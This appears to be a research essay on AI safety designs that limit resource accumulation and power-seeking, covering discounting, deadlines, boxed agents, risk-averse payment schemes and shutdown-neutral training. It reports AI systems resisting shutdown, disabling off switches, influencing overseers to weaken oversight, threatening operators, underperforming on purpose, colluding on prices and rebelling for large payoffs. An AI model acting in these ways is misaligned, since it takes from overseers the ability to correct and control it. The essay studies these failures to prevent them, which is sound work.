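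Heath tested this by training simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and using the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best version produced no hacks, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval came from a perfect forecast.

Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, and most settings had just one run. Its average return was −0.363, close to the −0.5 it would have got by doing nothing for a whole episode. Longer training might have made it competent or taught it to exploit mistakes in the classifiers. The agent rarely got even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to cheat, and the absence of hacks is weak evidence that approval from a model is safe.

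## What other harms can impatience bring?

An agent too impatient to build up resources may also see no point in preserving the ones that already exist, and it has less reason to fear punishment or protect its reputation.

### Harvesting a stock to extinction

A fish left in the sea is a kind of investment, because it breeds. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that the owner of an animal population can sometimes make the most profit by killing all of it, even with no competitors. This can happen only if the discount rate is high enough compared with the population's fastest growth rate and the last animals still sell for more than they cost to catch.

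In the simplest case, every tonne of fish brings the same profit whenever the owner catches it. A stock of x tonnes grows each year by

F(x) = rx(1 − x/K),

where K is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Leaving one more tonne in the sea adds r(1 − 2x/K) tonnes a year. As in the Keynes–Ramsey rule, the owner compares this return with ρ. The best stock to keep is the one at which the two are equal:

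x\* = (K/2)(1 − ρ/r).

If ρ is at least as high as r, the owner should leave no fish in the sea. Suppose r is 0.2 per year, K is 100,000 tonnes, the sea now holds 50,000 tonnes, and each tonne brings a profit of 1.

| Discount rate ρ per year | Best stock to keep (tonnes) | Yearly catch afterwards (tonnes) | Present value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37,500 | 4,688 | 106,250 |
| 0.1 | 25,000 | 3,750 | 62,500 |
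| 0.15 | 12,500 | 2,188 | 52,083 |
| 0.2 or more | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

*An illustrative calculation, in which the owner can catch fish as fast as it likes.*

This stock can sustain a catch of at most 5,000 tonnes a year, which has a present value of 5,000 at ρ = 1 per year, the rate in many of the earlier examples. Catching the whole stock immediately is worth ten times as much.

Rising catch costs can keep an owner from fishing a stock to extinction. If fish become harder to find as they grow scarce, each one left in the sea makes the others cheaper to catch, so the owner stops fishing earlier. If this effect is strong enough, conserving the stock can be profitable even when ρ is higher than the stock's growth rate at every size. Animals that gather in herds or shoals get less protection from scarcity, because they stay cheap to catch.

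A discount rate that declines with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting, doesn't reliably protect the fish stock either. The owner plans to fish heavily now and let the stock recover in later years, to which it applies a lower rate. If the owner keeps restarting this plan, the stock never recovers, and it can shrink until fishing it to extinction becomes the best plan.

Safety designers face a problem because conserving a stock and accumulating one are the same kind of choice. An agent spares these fish only if its discount rate is below 0.2 per year. But at that rate it would also hoard any resource that grew by more than about 22% a year, and an automated economy might grow much faster than that. The same conflict arises with machines that need servicing and customers who need looking after.

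### Damage that arrives late

Suppose an action brings a gain of 1 now and causes damage D after a time T. A discounting agent goes ahead if

D < e^(ρT).

At ρ = 1 per year, damage a year away has to be at least 2.7 times as large as the gain to deter the agent, and damage ten years away has to be at least 22,000 times as large. At 253 per year, the rate needed to deter the one-day break-in described earlier, the agent would dump a pollutant for a small saving unless the harm a month later was about a billion times as large. This is true even if the reward function includes the full harm from the pollution.

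An impatient agent also has reason to borrow. If it borrows 1 now and repays e^(iT) after T years, it gains whenever the interest rate i is below its discount rate ρ. At ρ = 1 per year, it would accept a continuously compounded interest rate of 90%. Because a loan provides money immediately, impatience can encourage an agent to acquire resources if someone is willing to wait for payment.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, varied γ in experiments on side effects. Their method, AUP, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. They generated 30 such goals at random and subtracted this penalty from the agent's reward for taking action a in state s:

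λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ is the discounted reward the agent could collect if it pursued goal i from then on, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one small grid world, the agent had to reach a target without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck permanently. The best discount factor γ was about 0.996. With a low γ, the Qᵢ depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so almost any movement brought a large penalty. Performance also fell as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the Qᵢ. The agent's planning and the penalty used the same γ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of impatience.

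The researchers then held γ at 0.996 and changed the design of the penalty. In the other four tests, the agent had to avoid bumping into a person, leave its off switch alone, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and let a pallet reach the person waiting for it.

| Version of the agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Full AUP, which simulates the effects of an action up to step 9 | None |
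| AUP learned without a model, comparing a single step | Off switch |
| Compares with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Compares with a world in which the agent never acted | Vase |
| Penalises only losses of ability | Off switch |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method | Off switch, vase |

The agent without a penalty was patient, but it still pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person, because neither affected its reward. So a low discount rate does not protect against harms that the designer forgot to include in the reward.

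The off-switch test shows how a penalty can miss a delayed effect. Suppose the only other goal is to stay on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so a one-step comparison finds a difference of only 1 between disabling the switch and waiting. Comparing with a shutdown gives a difference of 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996 but only 2 at γ = 0.5. A designer could perhaps give the penalty its own high γ, so that an agent impatient about its task still counted lasting changes, but Turner and colleagues did not test this.

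### Cooperation under the threat of punishment

Impatience also weakens the threats that people use to enforce agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S, with T > R > P > S. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

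Now suppose the game never ends, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A player that keeps cooperating earns R/(1−γ). A player that defects now earns T once and P from then on, which is worth T + γP/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1−γ) ≥ T + γP/(1−γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and rearranging gives

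γ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.5. Cooperation requires more patience when punishment is less reliable or more forgiving. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold of (T−R)/(T−R+φ(R−P)) when a player notices a defection only with probability φ. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies a forgiving strategy called Pavlov, under which players return to cooperation after one round of punishment. Pavlov requires γ to be above (T−R)/(R−P).

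| Response to a defection | Lowest γ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| Permanent defection, always triggered | 0.5 |
| Permanent defection, triggered half the time | 0.67 |
| Permanent defection, triggered one time in ten | 0.91 |
| Three rounds of defection | 0.54 |
| One round of defection | None below 1 |

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bertrand and colleagues note that always defecting also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

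These thresholds apply to γ per round, so whether an agent cooperates depends on how often the players meet. An agent with ρ = 1 per year has a γ of 0.92 between monthly meetings and 0.37 between yearly ones. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger can keep it cooperating with a partner it meets monthly but not with one it meets yearly. At ρ = 253 per year, it would cooperate only with partners it met at least once a day.

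Overseers face the same difficulty. Suppose an agent earns the same reward at every step, and the worst they can do is switch it off afterwards. At γ = 0.5, it would break a rule for any immediate gain above one step's reward. Impatience makes an agent easier to switch off, but for the same reason the threat of doing so hardly deters it. (A promise to pay an AI later for cooperating now loses force in the same way.)

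Reputation is another asset that brings rewards slowly. If honest dealing earns 1 per step, and cheating earns 5 once and nothing afterwards, the agent should stay honest only if γ is at least 0.8. A more impatient agent would do better to cheat at the first opportunity.

### Pricing algorithms and collusion

Weaker cooperation is welcome when the cooperation does harm. Companies that keep prices high together face a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means undercutting a rival. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices, remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round and had no other way to communicate. The researchers measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

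At γ = 0.95, the average profit gain was over 80%. It fell smoothly as γ fell, reaching 16% at γ = 0.35. Even that 16% may overstate the collusion, since a gain of about 12% could arise because the price list didn't include the exact competitive price. In theory, grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices in this market only if γ is above about 0.40. The profit gain rose slightly when γ fell below 0.35, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that lowering γ also changes how quickly the programs replace old information with new.

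Keppo and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They told a version of DeepSeek-R1 to maximise discounted profit and stated the discount factor in its prompt.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both with γ = 0.95 | 22% |
| One with γ = 0.95, one with γ = 0 | 10% |
| Both with γ = 0 | About 0% |

One impatient seller removed only about half of the overcharge. Each figure comes from ten runs. The models were instructed to be impatient, so the experiment doesn't show what training with a low γ would do.

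Researchers disagree about why the prices are high. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price, and then both returned to the old level. They interpreted this as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs at γ = 0.95 and found the same response. But they also found it when they forced a program to raise its price, which punishment doesn't easily explain.

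They then calculated the best way to exploit each program's fixed strategy. A single round of undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best long-run plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. They also tested the programs against a grim-trigger opponent, which cooperates until it is undercut and then punishes permanently. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it. They conclude that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable deviations.

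Collusion of this kind doesn't need patience at all. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse two sellers with γ = 0 that can each charge 2 or 0.5. If both charge 2, each earns 1. A seller that undercuts earns 1.25, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. The formula above says that grim trigger needs γ to be at least 0.4, but these sellers can still settle on the high price:

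1. Both charge 2 and learn that it earns 1.
2. One tries 0.5, earns more and keeps doing it, and the other soon follows.
3. Both now earn 0.625 from the low price, but each still remembers earning 1 from the high one.
4. Both go back to 2, so neither learns how badly the high price does against a rival charging 0.5.

Better information solves this problem. If each seller also works out what its other price would have earned in every round, both end up charging 0.5. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a compatible conclusion, that regulators can't rely on simple, myopic rules to prevent high prices. In *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), where sellers revise their algorithms at different times, a low effective discount factor can even make monopoly pricing the only equilibrium.

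In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues defend their original interpretation that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the published version of that reply counts the effect of the discount factor, γ, as evidence. Their audit used only γ = 0.95, so it doesn't overturn the finding that profits fall as γ falls. It does make the explanation for that finding less certain, because γ affects learning as well as the value of future punishment.

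More capable algorithms may fit the theory better. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes some that learned collusive strategies much faster than Q-learning, and in some runs these strategies were best responses to each other. If threats keep prices high, impatience should help lower them, but a seller that reprices every hour would need a discount rate above 8,000 per year to bring γ below 0.4.

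### Comparing the harms

Applying three discount rates to the same set of choices shows which harms disappear and which take their place.

| Does the agent… | ρ = 0.03 per year | ρ = 1 per year | ρ = 300 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgo reward for five years to multiply it by ten? | Yes | No | No |
| give up a day's reward for a break-in that doubles later reward? | Yes | Yes | No |
| keep the fish stock alive? | Yes | No | No |
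| avoid damage a year away worth ten times its gain? | Yes | Yes | No |
| have reason to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner it meets monthly? | Yes | Yes | No |
| have reason to collude on hourly prices under grim trigger? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Illustrative calculations from the formulas above, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a collusion threshold of γ = 0.4.*

A rate of 1 per year prevents slow accumulation but is already high enough to lead the agent to fish the species to extinction. A rate of 300 also prevents the break-in, but it makes the agent careless and unreliable and still leaves collusion on hourly prices possible. That could be worthwhile if the alternative were a permanent loss of human control, since people can repair many kinds of neglect. But they can't bring back an extinct species, and catch limits backed by fines would do little to restrain an agent that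 ignored penalties a few weeks away.

Charging the agent when it acts works at any γ. For example, a fee on each tonne of fish could make further fishing unprofitable once the stock fell to a chosen level. Someone has to foresee the damage to set the fee, much as MONA's overseer has to foresee an action's consequences.

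## Do other limits on accumulation cost less than impatience?

An agent can stay patient if its designers penalize harmful acts or limit what it can gain from resources. To compare these approaches, suppose an agent runs an online shop and earns 1 unit of reward a day. It can earn nothing for ten days while it acquires more servers, and then earn 2 a day, or it can steal the servers in one day. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per day, the agent rejects the slow plan because it would need to earn about 2.9 a day afterward to make up for the wait, but it accepts a theft that is certain to work.

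### Fixed deadlines

An agent with a fixed deadline counts every reward in full until a set time and ignores everything afterwards. With N days left, the shop agent earns N if it carries on as before and 2(N−10) if it acquires the servers first, so it invests only if more than 20 days remain. In general, giving up d days of reward is worthwhile when

k > N/(N−d).

| Days left | k needed for a ten-day investment | k needed for a one-day theft |
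|---|---|---|
| 10 | No k is enough | 1.11 |
| 11 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Unlike a discount rate, a deadline rules out projects that pay off too late, however large the payoff. It also interferes less with long tasks, because distant rewards keep their full weight if they arrive before the deadline. But it does almost nothing to deter quick thefts, and it permits slow accumulation while plenty of time remains.

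*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2022 proposal by Dalrymple to use time-bounded goals so that an agent prefers to shut down after a certain period. The agent may still resist shutdown before the deadline. In Saklakov's model, where each step carries a 1% chance of shutdown and a takeover uses up one step, an agent that doesn't discount takes control if it has 15 or more steps left.

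The agent also ignores any harm that falls after the deadline, whereas a discounting agent gives it at least a little weight. A known deadline also makes cooperation harder. If two players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. Because they will defect in the last round regardless, neither can deter a defection in the round before by threatening to punish it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

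### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a deadline with physical isolation. Their design, Boxed Myopic AI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It counts only the current episode's reward, though an episode can last many steps. They argue that such an agent gains nothing from power in the outside world:

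1. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there before leaving the room.
2. When the operator leaves, the episode ends.
3. By then, the agent has already received all the reward it cares about.

If this agent persuaded the operator to buy servers, the purchase would come too late to help it. It can still work toward a later benefit within the episode, for instance by asking questions for ten steps so that it can give a better answer at the end.

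The argument works only if the agent learns an accurate model of how its actions lead to reward, but a false model could also fit everything the agent has seen so far. For example, the model might imply that the agent's reward depends on what the operator does after leaving. The agent would then have a reason to influence the outside world.

To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models that use less memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than a correct one, roughly because it has to represent a larger system. If this Space Requirements Assumption holds, a severe enough penalty on memory makes the agent as likely as the designer wishes to eventually use only harmless models. As early evidence, they report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

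Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor. But both results hold only in the limit, after enough episodes, and the algorithm requires far too much computation to run. For the early period, they argue informally that long before the agent knows enough about the world to make elaborate plans, it should learn that opening the door ends its reward.

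They discuss two further problems. First, the agent has reason to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. They suggest that operators ask in the next episode for the best argument against the answer, and become better judges with each round. Second, the agent could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the agent can act on the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing. The agent would also have a reason to talk the operator out of leaving early, since leaving would cut off its reward.

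Confining an agent to a sealed room allows long chains of reasoning that a steep discount rate would discourage, but it prevents the agent from running a shop. Most current agents work by running code, using websites and sending messages, so the room would limit their usefulness more than impatience does.

### Making extra resources worth less

An agent might also have little use for a fortune because each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research organisation, recommends that AI companies try to train this attitude into their systems. Its suggested utility function is

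u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses value. With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $394 has a utility of 0.98. The whole universe has a utility of 1.

This makes it possible to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability q and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If the AI cooperates, it believes that humans will pay it x dollars with probability s, and otherwise nothing. It cooperates if

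s(1 − e^(−αx)) > q,

which means that the payment has to exceed

x = (1/α) × ln(s/(s−q)).

Forethought's example has q = 0.5 and s = 0.51. The formula gives 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. An AI that valued every dollar equally would hold out for 98% of the universe. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a present value of $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

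| Chance that humans pay, as the AI sees it | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | No payment is enough |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 90% | $81 |

*Calculated from the formula, with α = 0.01 and an even chance of a successful rebellion.*

The AI's trust therefore matters much more than the size of the offer, and no payment can persuade an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes that weaker AIs, which are less confident of winning, will first help align the stronger ones.

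Suppose the shop agent has this utility function and fully trusts that it will receive $394 of future pay. If a failed theft would lose it that pay, it steals only if its chance of success is above 98%, however much it could steal. But it still prefers more money to less, so risk aversion doesn't deter it from accumulating money safely. It accepts the ten-day plan if the extra profit is certain and the agent gets to keep it.

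A higher α isn't always safer. Forethought compares the $394 offer, which the AI thinks has a 51% chance of being honoured, with stealing $10 at a 99% chance of success. The AI cooperates at α = 0.01 but tries to steal the $10 when α is above about 0.07. A much lower α can still work if humans pay more. At α = 0.000001, the required payment is $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could be worth paying for superintelligent labour.

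### Can a cautious agent still do useful work?

Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI can still take risks for its employer, because it is cautious only about its own wealth. Hedge-fund traders are usually cautious with their own money too, but their bonuses encourage them to take more risks with the fund's. An employer could reward an AI in the same way. A rich AI also doesn't have to become lazy, because its utility function describes its choices between gambles and doesn't determine how hard it works for the next dollar.

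Payment might even improve the work of a misaligned AI, which could otherwise underperform on purpose. Suppose that proving a safety result would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that valued all dollars equally would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while one with α = 0.01 would want $1.99.

Some evidence suggests, though, that an AI's caution can carry over to how it handles other people's money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The change affected its economic forecasts and persisted despite prompts meant to counteract it. The researchers warn that it can discourage valuable risk-taking. A cautious AI might therefore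 be less useful to an investor who wants bold advice.

Forethought considers several other objections:

- **The AI might spend its pay on a rebellion.** Forethought replies that small wages add little to the power of an AI that already runs companies or advises leaders.
- **Someone else might outbid the developer.** If the AI gives an outsider's promise no more than a 50% chance, it prefers $394 at 51%, even if the outsider offers the universe.
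- **The AI might reason its way out of caution.** Its preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit them with the usual sequences of bad trades. Repeating a gamble many times doesn't make it attractive either.
- **The AI might refuse an instruction that slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe.** Payment helps if the AI can use it to soften the disaster. With a 90% chance of receiving and spending its pay in a catastrophe, the AI would tolerate a roughly tenfold increase in risk. Some instructions might raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, so Forethought advises against combining this design with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

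### Does caution carry over to high stakes?

Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested how far caution learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained models on choices with prizes of up to $100, then offered them a choice between cooperating for a likely but modest payment and rebelling for a less likely but astronomical one.

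| Training method for Qwen3-8B | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Imitating cautious answers | 70% |

Models from other families and of other sizes gave similar results, and the training did not significantly reduce scores on a test of general knowledge. Simple methods had a large effect, but the best model still rebelled in almost a third of cases. If an agent met ten such situations and chose independently each time, it would cooperate in all ten only about 3% of the time.

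Zhang and colleagues also found that the caution partly carried over to computing time, lives saved and money belonging to a user. This is encouraging for safety, since an AI might want many kinds of resources. But it weakens Forethought's argument about usefulness, which depends on the AI's caution about its own wealth staying separate from its work for others.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) extended the evidence to other models and a different method. After training on a written account of the desired character, models of 9 to 31 billion parameters became more risk-averse in unfamiliar settings. The amount of training text mattered most. It is still unclear whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for payments to secure their cooperation.

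Leading models already show some of the desired pattern. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the share of a gamble's expected value that a model would give up for certainty. As the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, this share rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

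These shares are far below what Forethought's plan needs. An AI with α = 0.000001, Forethought's less risk-averse example, would give up 93% of the expected value of a coin toss between nothing and $20 million. Because the share changes with the stakes, a developer also can't infer a model's behaviour at high stakes from a test at low ones.

### Paying an impatient agent

Adding a high discount rate ρ to risk aversion makes the agent more expensive to pay. A payment after T years has to be e^(ρT) times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same to the agent, though a steady wage only has to rise in proportion to ρ.

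| Agent's discount rate | Daily wage worth $393 now | Single payment after five years worth $393 now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year (ρ = 0.095) | $0.10 | $633 |
| 100% a year (ρ = 0.69) | $0.75 | $12,600 |
| ρ = 1 per year | $1.08 | $58,000 |
| ρ = 253 per year | $273 | About 10⁵⁵² dollars |

*The $633 is Forethought's figure. The other amounts for higher rates are illustrative calculations, which assume that the wage continues indefinitely.*

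Humans can still afford to pay an impatient AI if they pay it promptly. But Forethought suggests delaying payment for work such as alignment research, whose quality people may not be able to judge until years later. A high discount rate would make delayed payment very expensive or impossible.

Impatience means that a delayed payment for cooperation must be larger, but it doesn't make a quick takeover much less attractive to a risk-averse AI. Suppose a takeover would bring the AI $500 trillion after a month. At ρ = 253 per year, this has a present value of about $350,000. With α = 0.01, that is still so much money that the utility is almost exactly 1.

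Impatience does help to limit savings. Suppose a patient AI could safely invest its 10 cents a day at 0.59 a year, the growth rate estimated earlier for an automated economy. It would have about $23,000 after ten years, and a million copies that pooled their savings would have $23 billion. Forethought expects risk-averse AIs to avoid risky investments, but they could still make safe ones. An AI with a discount rate above 0.59 would have no reason to save at that return.

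### No preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley's Third Theorem, which relates an agent's patience to how much it will give up to control its off switch, assumes that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. He proposes training agents that violate this assumption. They would have a preference between two courses of events only if both end in shutdown at the same time.

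Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because a small bonus for one option need not create a preference. An agent that is indifferent between stopping on day 10 and stopping on day 50 would prefer day 50 if it came with a one-cent bonus. People sometimes have a preferential gap between two very different careers, and a slightly higher salary in one doesn't settle the choice.

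Thornley argues that, when outcomes are uncertain, such an agent would follow a rule called Neutrality+. For each option, the agent works out how well it would do if shutdown came at each possible time. It then adds up these values, ignoring how likely each time is, and chooses the option with the highest total. It therefore acts roughly like someone who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying on any given day.

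Suppose the shop agent might be shut down after 10, 20 or 50 days, and its utility is its total reward.

| Option | Stops after 10 days | Stops after 20 days | Stops after 50 days | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Spend ten days acquiring servers | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Spend one day disabling the off switch | 9 | 19 | 49 | 77 |

The agent refuses to disable the switch, even if disabling it would guarantee all 50 days. But it acquires the servers, so the design protects the off switch without limiting accumulation. (If the agent instead measured its reward as a share of the most it could earn by each date, it would carry on as before, with a sum of 2.6 against 2.) The agent also has no reason to refuse a method of tampering that doesn't require it to give anything up, so a designer would want every method to require it to give up something.

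### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train these preferences, which Cullen and colleagues then applied to larger systems. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins before it shuts down. In each game, it can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c is

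λ^(a − (i−1)/n) × c/m.

In this formula, i is the number of the current game, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the same length of game, n is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, discounts reward for repeating a length, not for delay.

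With two game lengths to choose from and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long game four times in a row gets 0.81 times the normal reward for a fifth long game and 1.23 times for a short one. It can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

Cullen and colleagues tested agents on games not used in training. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects, and neutrality is 1 when the agent chooses both lengths equally often.

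| System | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agent (PPO) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agent (A2C, another learning method) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The new training improved the game-playing agents' results in unfamiliar games, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting. The language model took longer than usual to become fully useful.

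Its behaviour towards overseers was less reassuring. In a separate test, each model could influence a human overseer in a way that raised its expected reward but weakened oversight. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the neutral one 47%. An agent that followed Neutrality+ should never have done so, because the other option gave more reward for each length of game.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports later results for larger models that could pay to change when they were shut down. Training reduced the average probability that they would pay from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards. The models still paid in roughly a quarter of cases, so training weakened their preference for a particular time of shutdown but did not reliably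 produce the behaviour that the theory predicts.

Thorstad objects that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax". Even if pressing the button gives an agent time to collect far more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time. For example, if the short game offers 2 coins and the long one 100, the neutral agent collects 51 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit. With two possible game lengths, though, the neutral agent always collects, on average, at least half the coins it could have, whereas an impatient agent may give up almost all of them.

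Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. They argue that an agent following Neutrality+ could still be useful in the ordinary sense, because it would plan for the future while treating its chance of shutdown as fixed, but they haven't tested this yet. It is also unclear whether training can make neutrality more robust than good values. They expect robust neutrality to be easier to train, because a developer can observe the length of a game exactly and reward it accurately, while judging whether an agent has good values is much harder.
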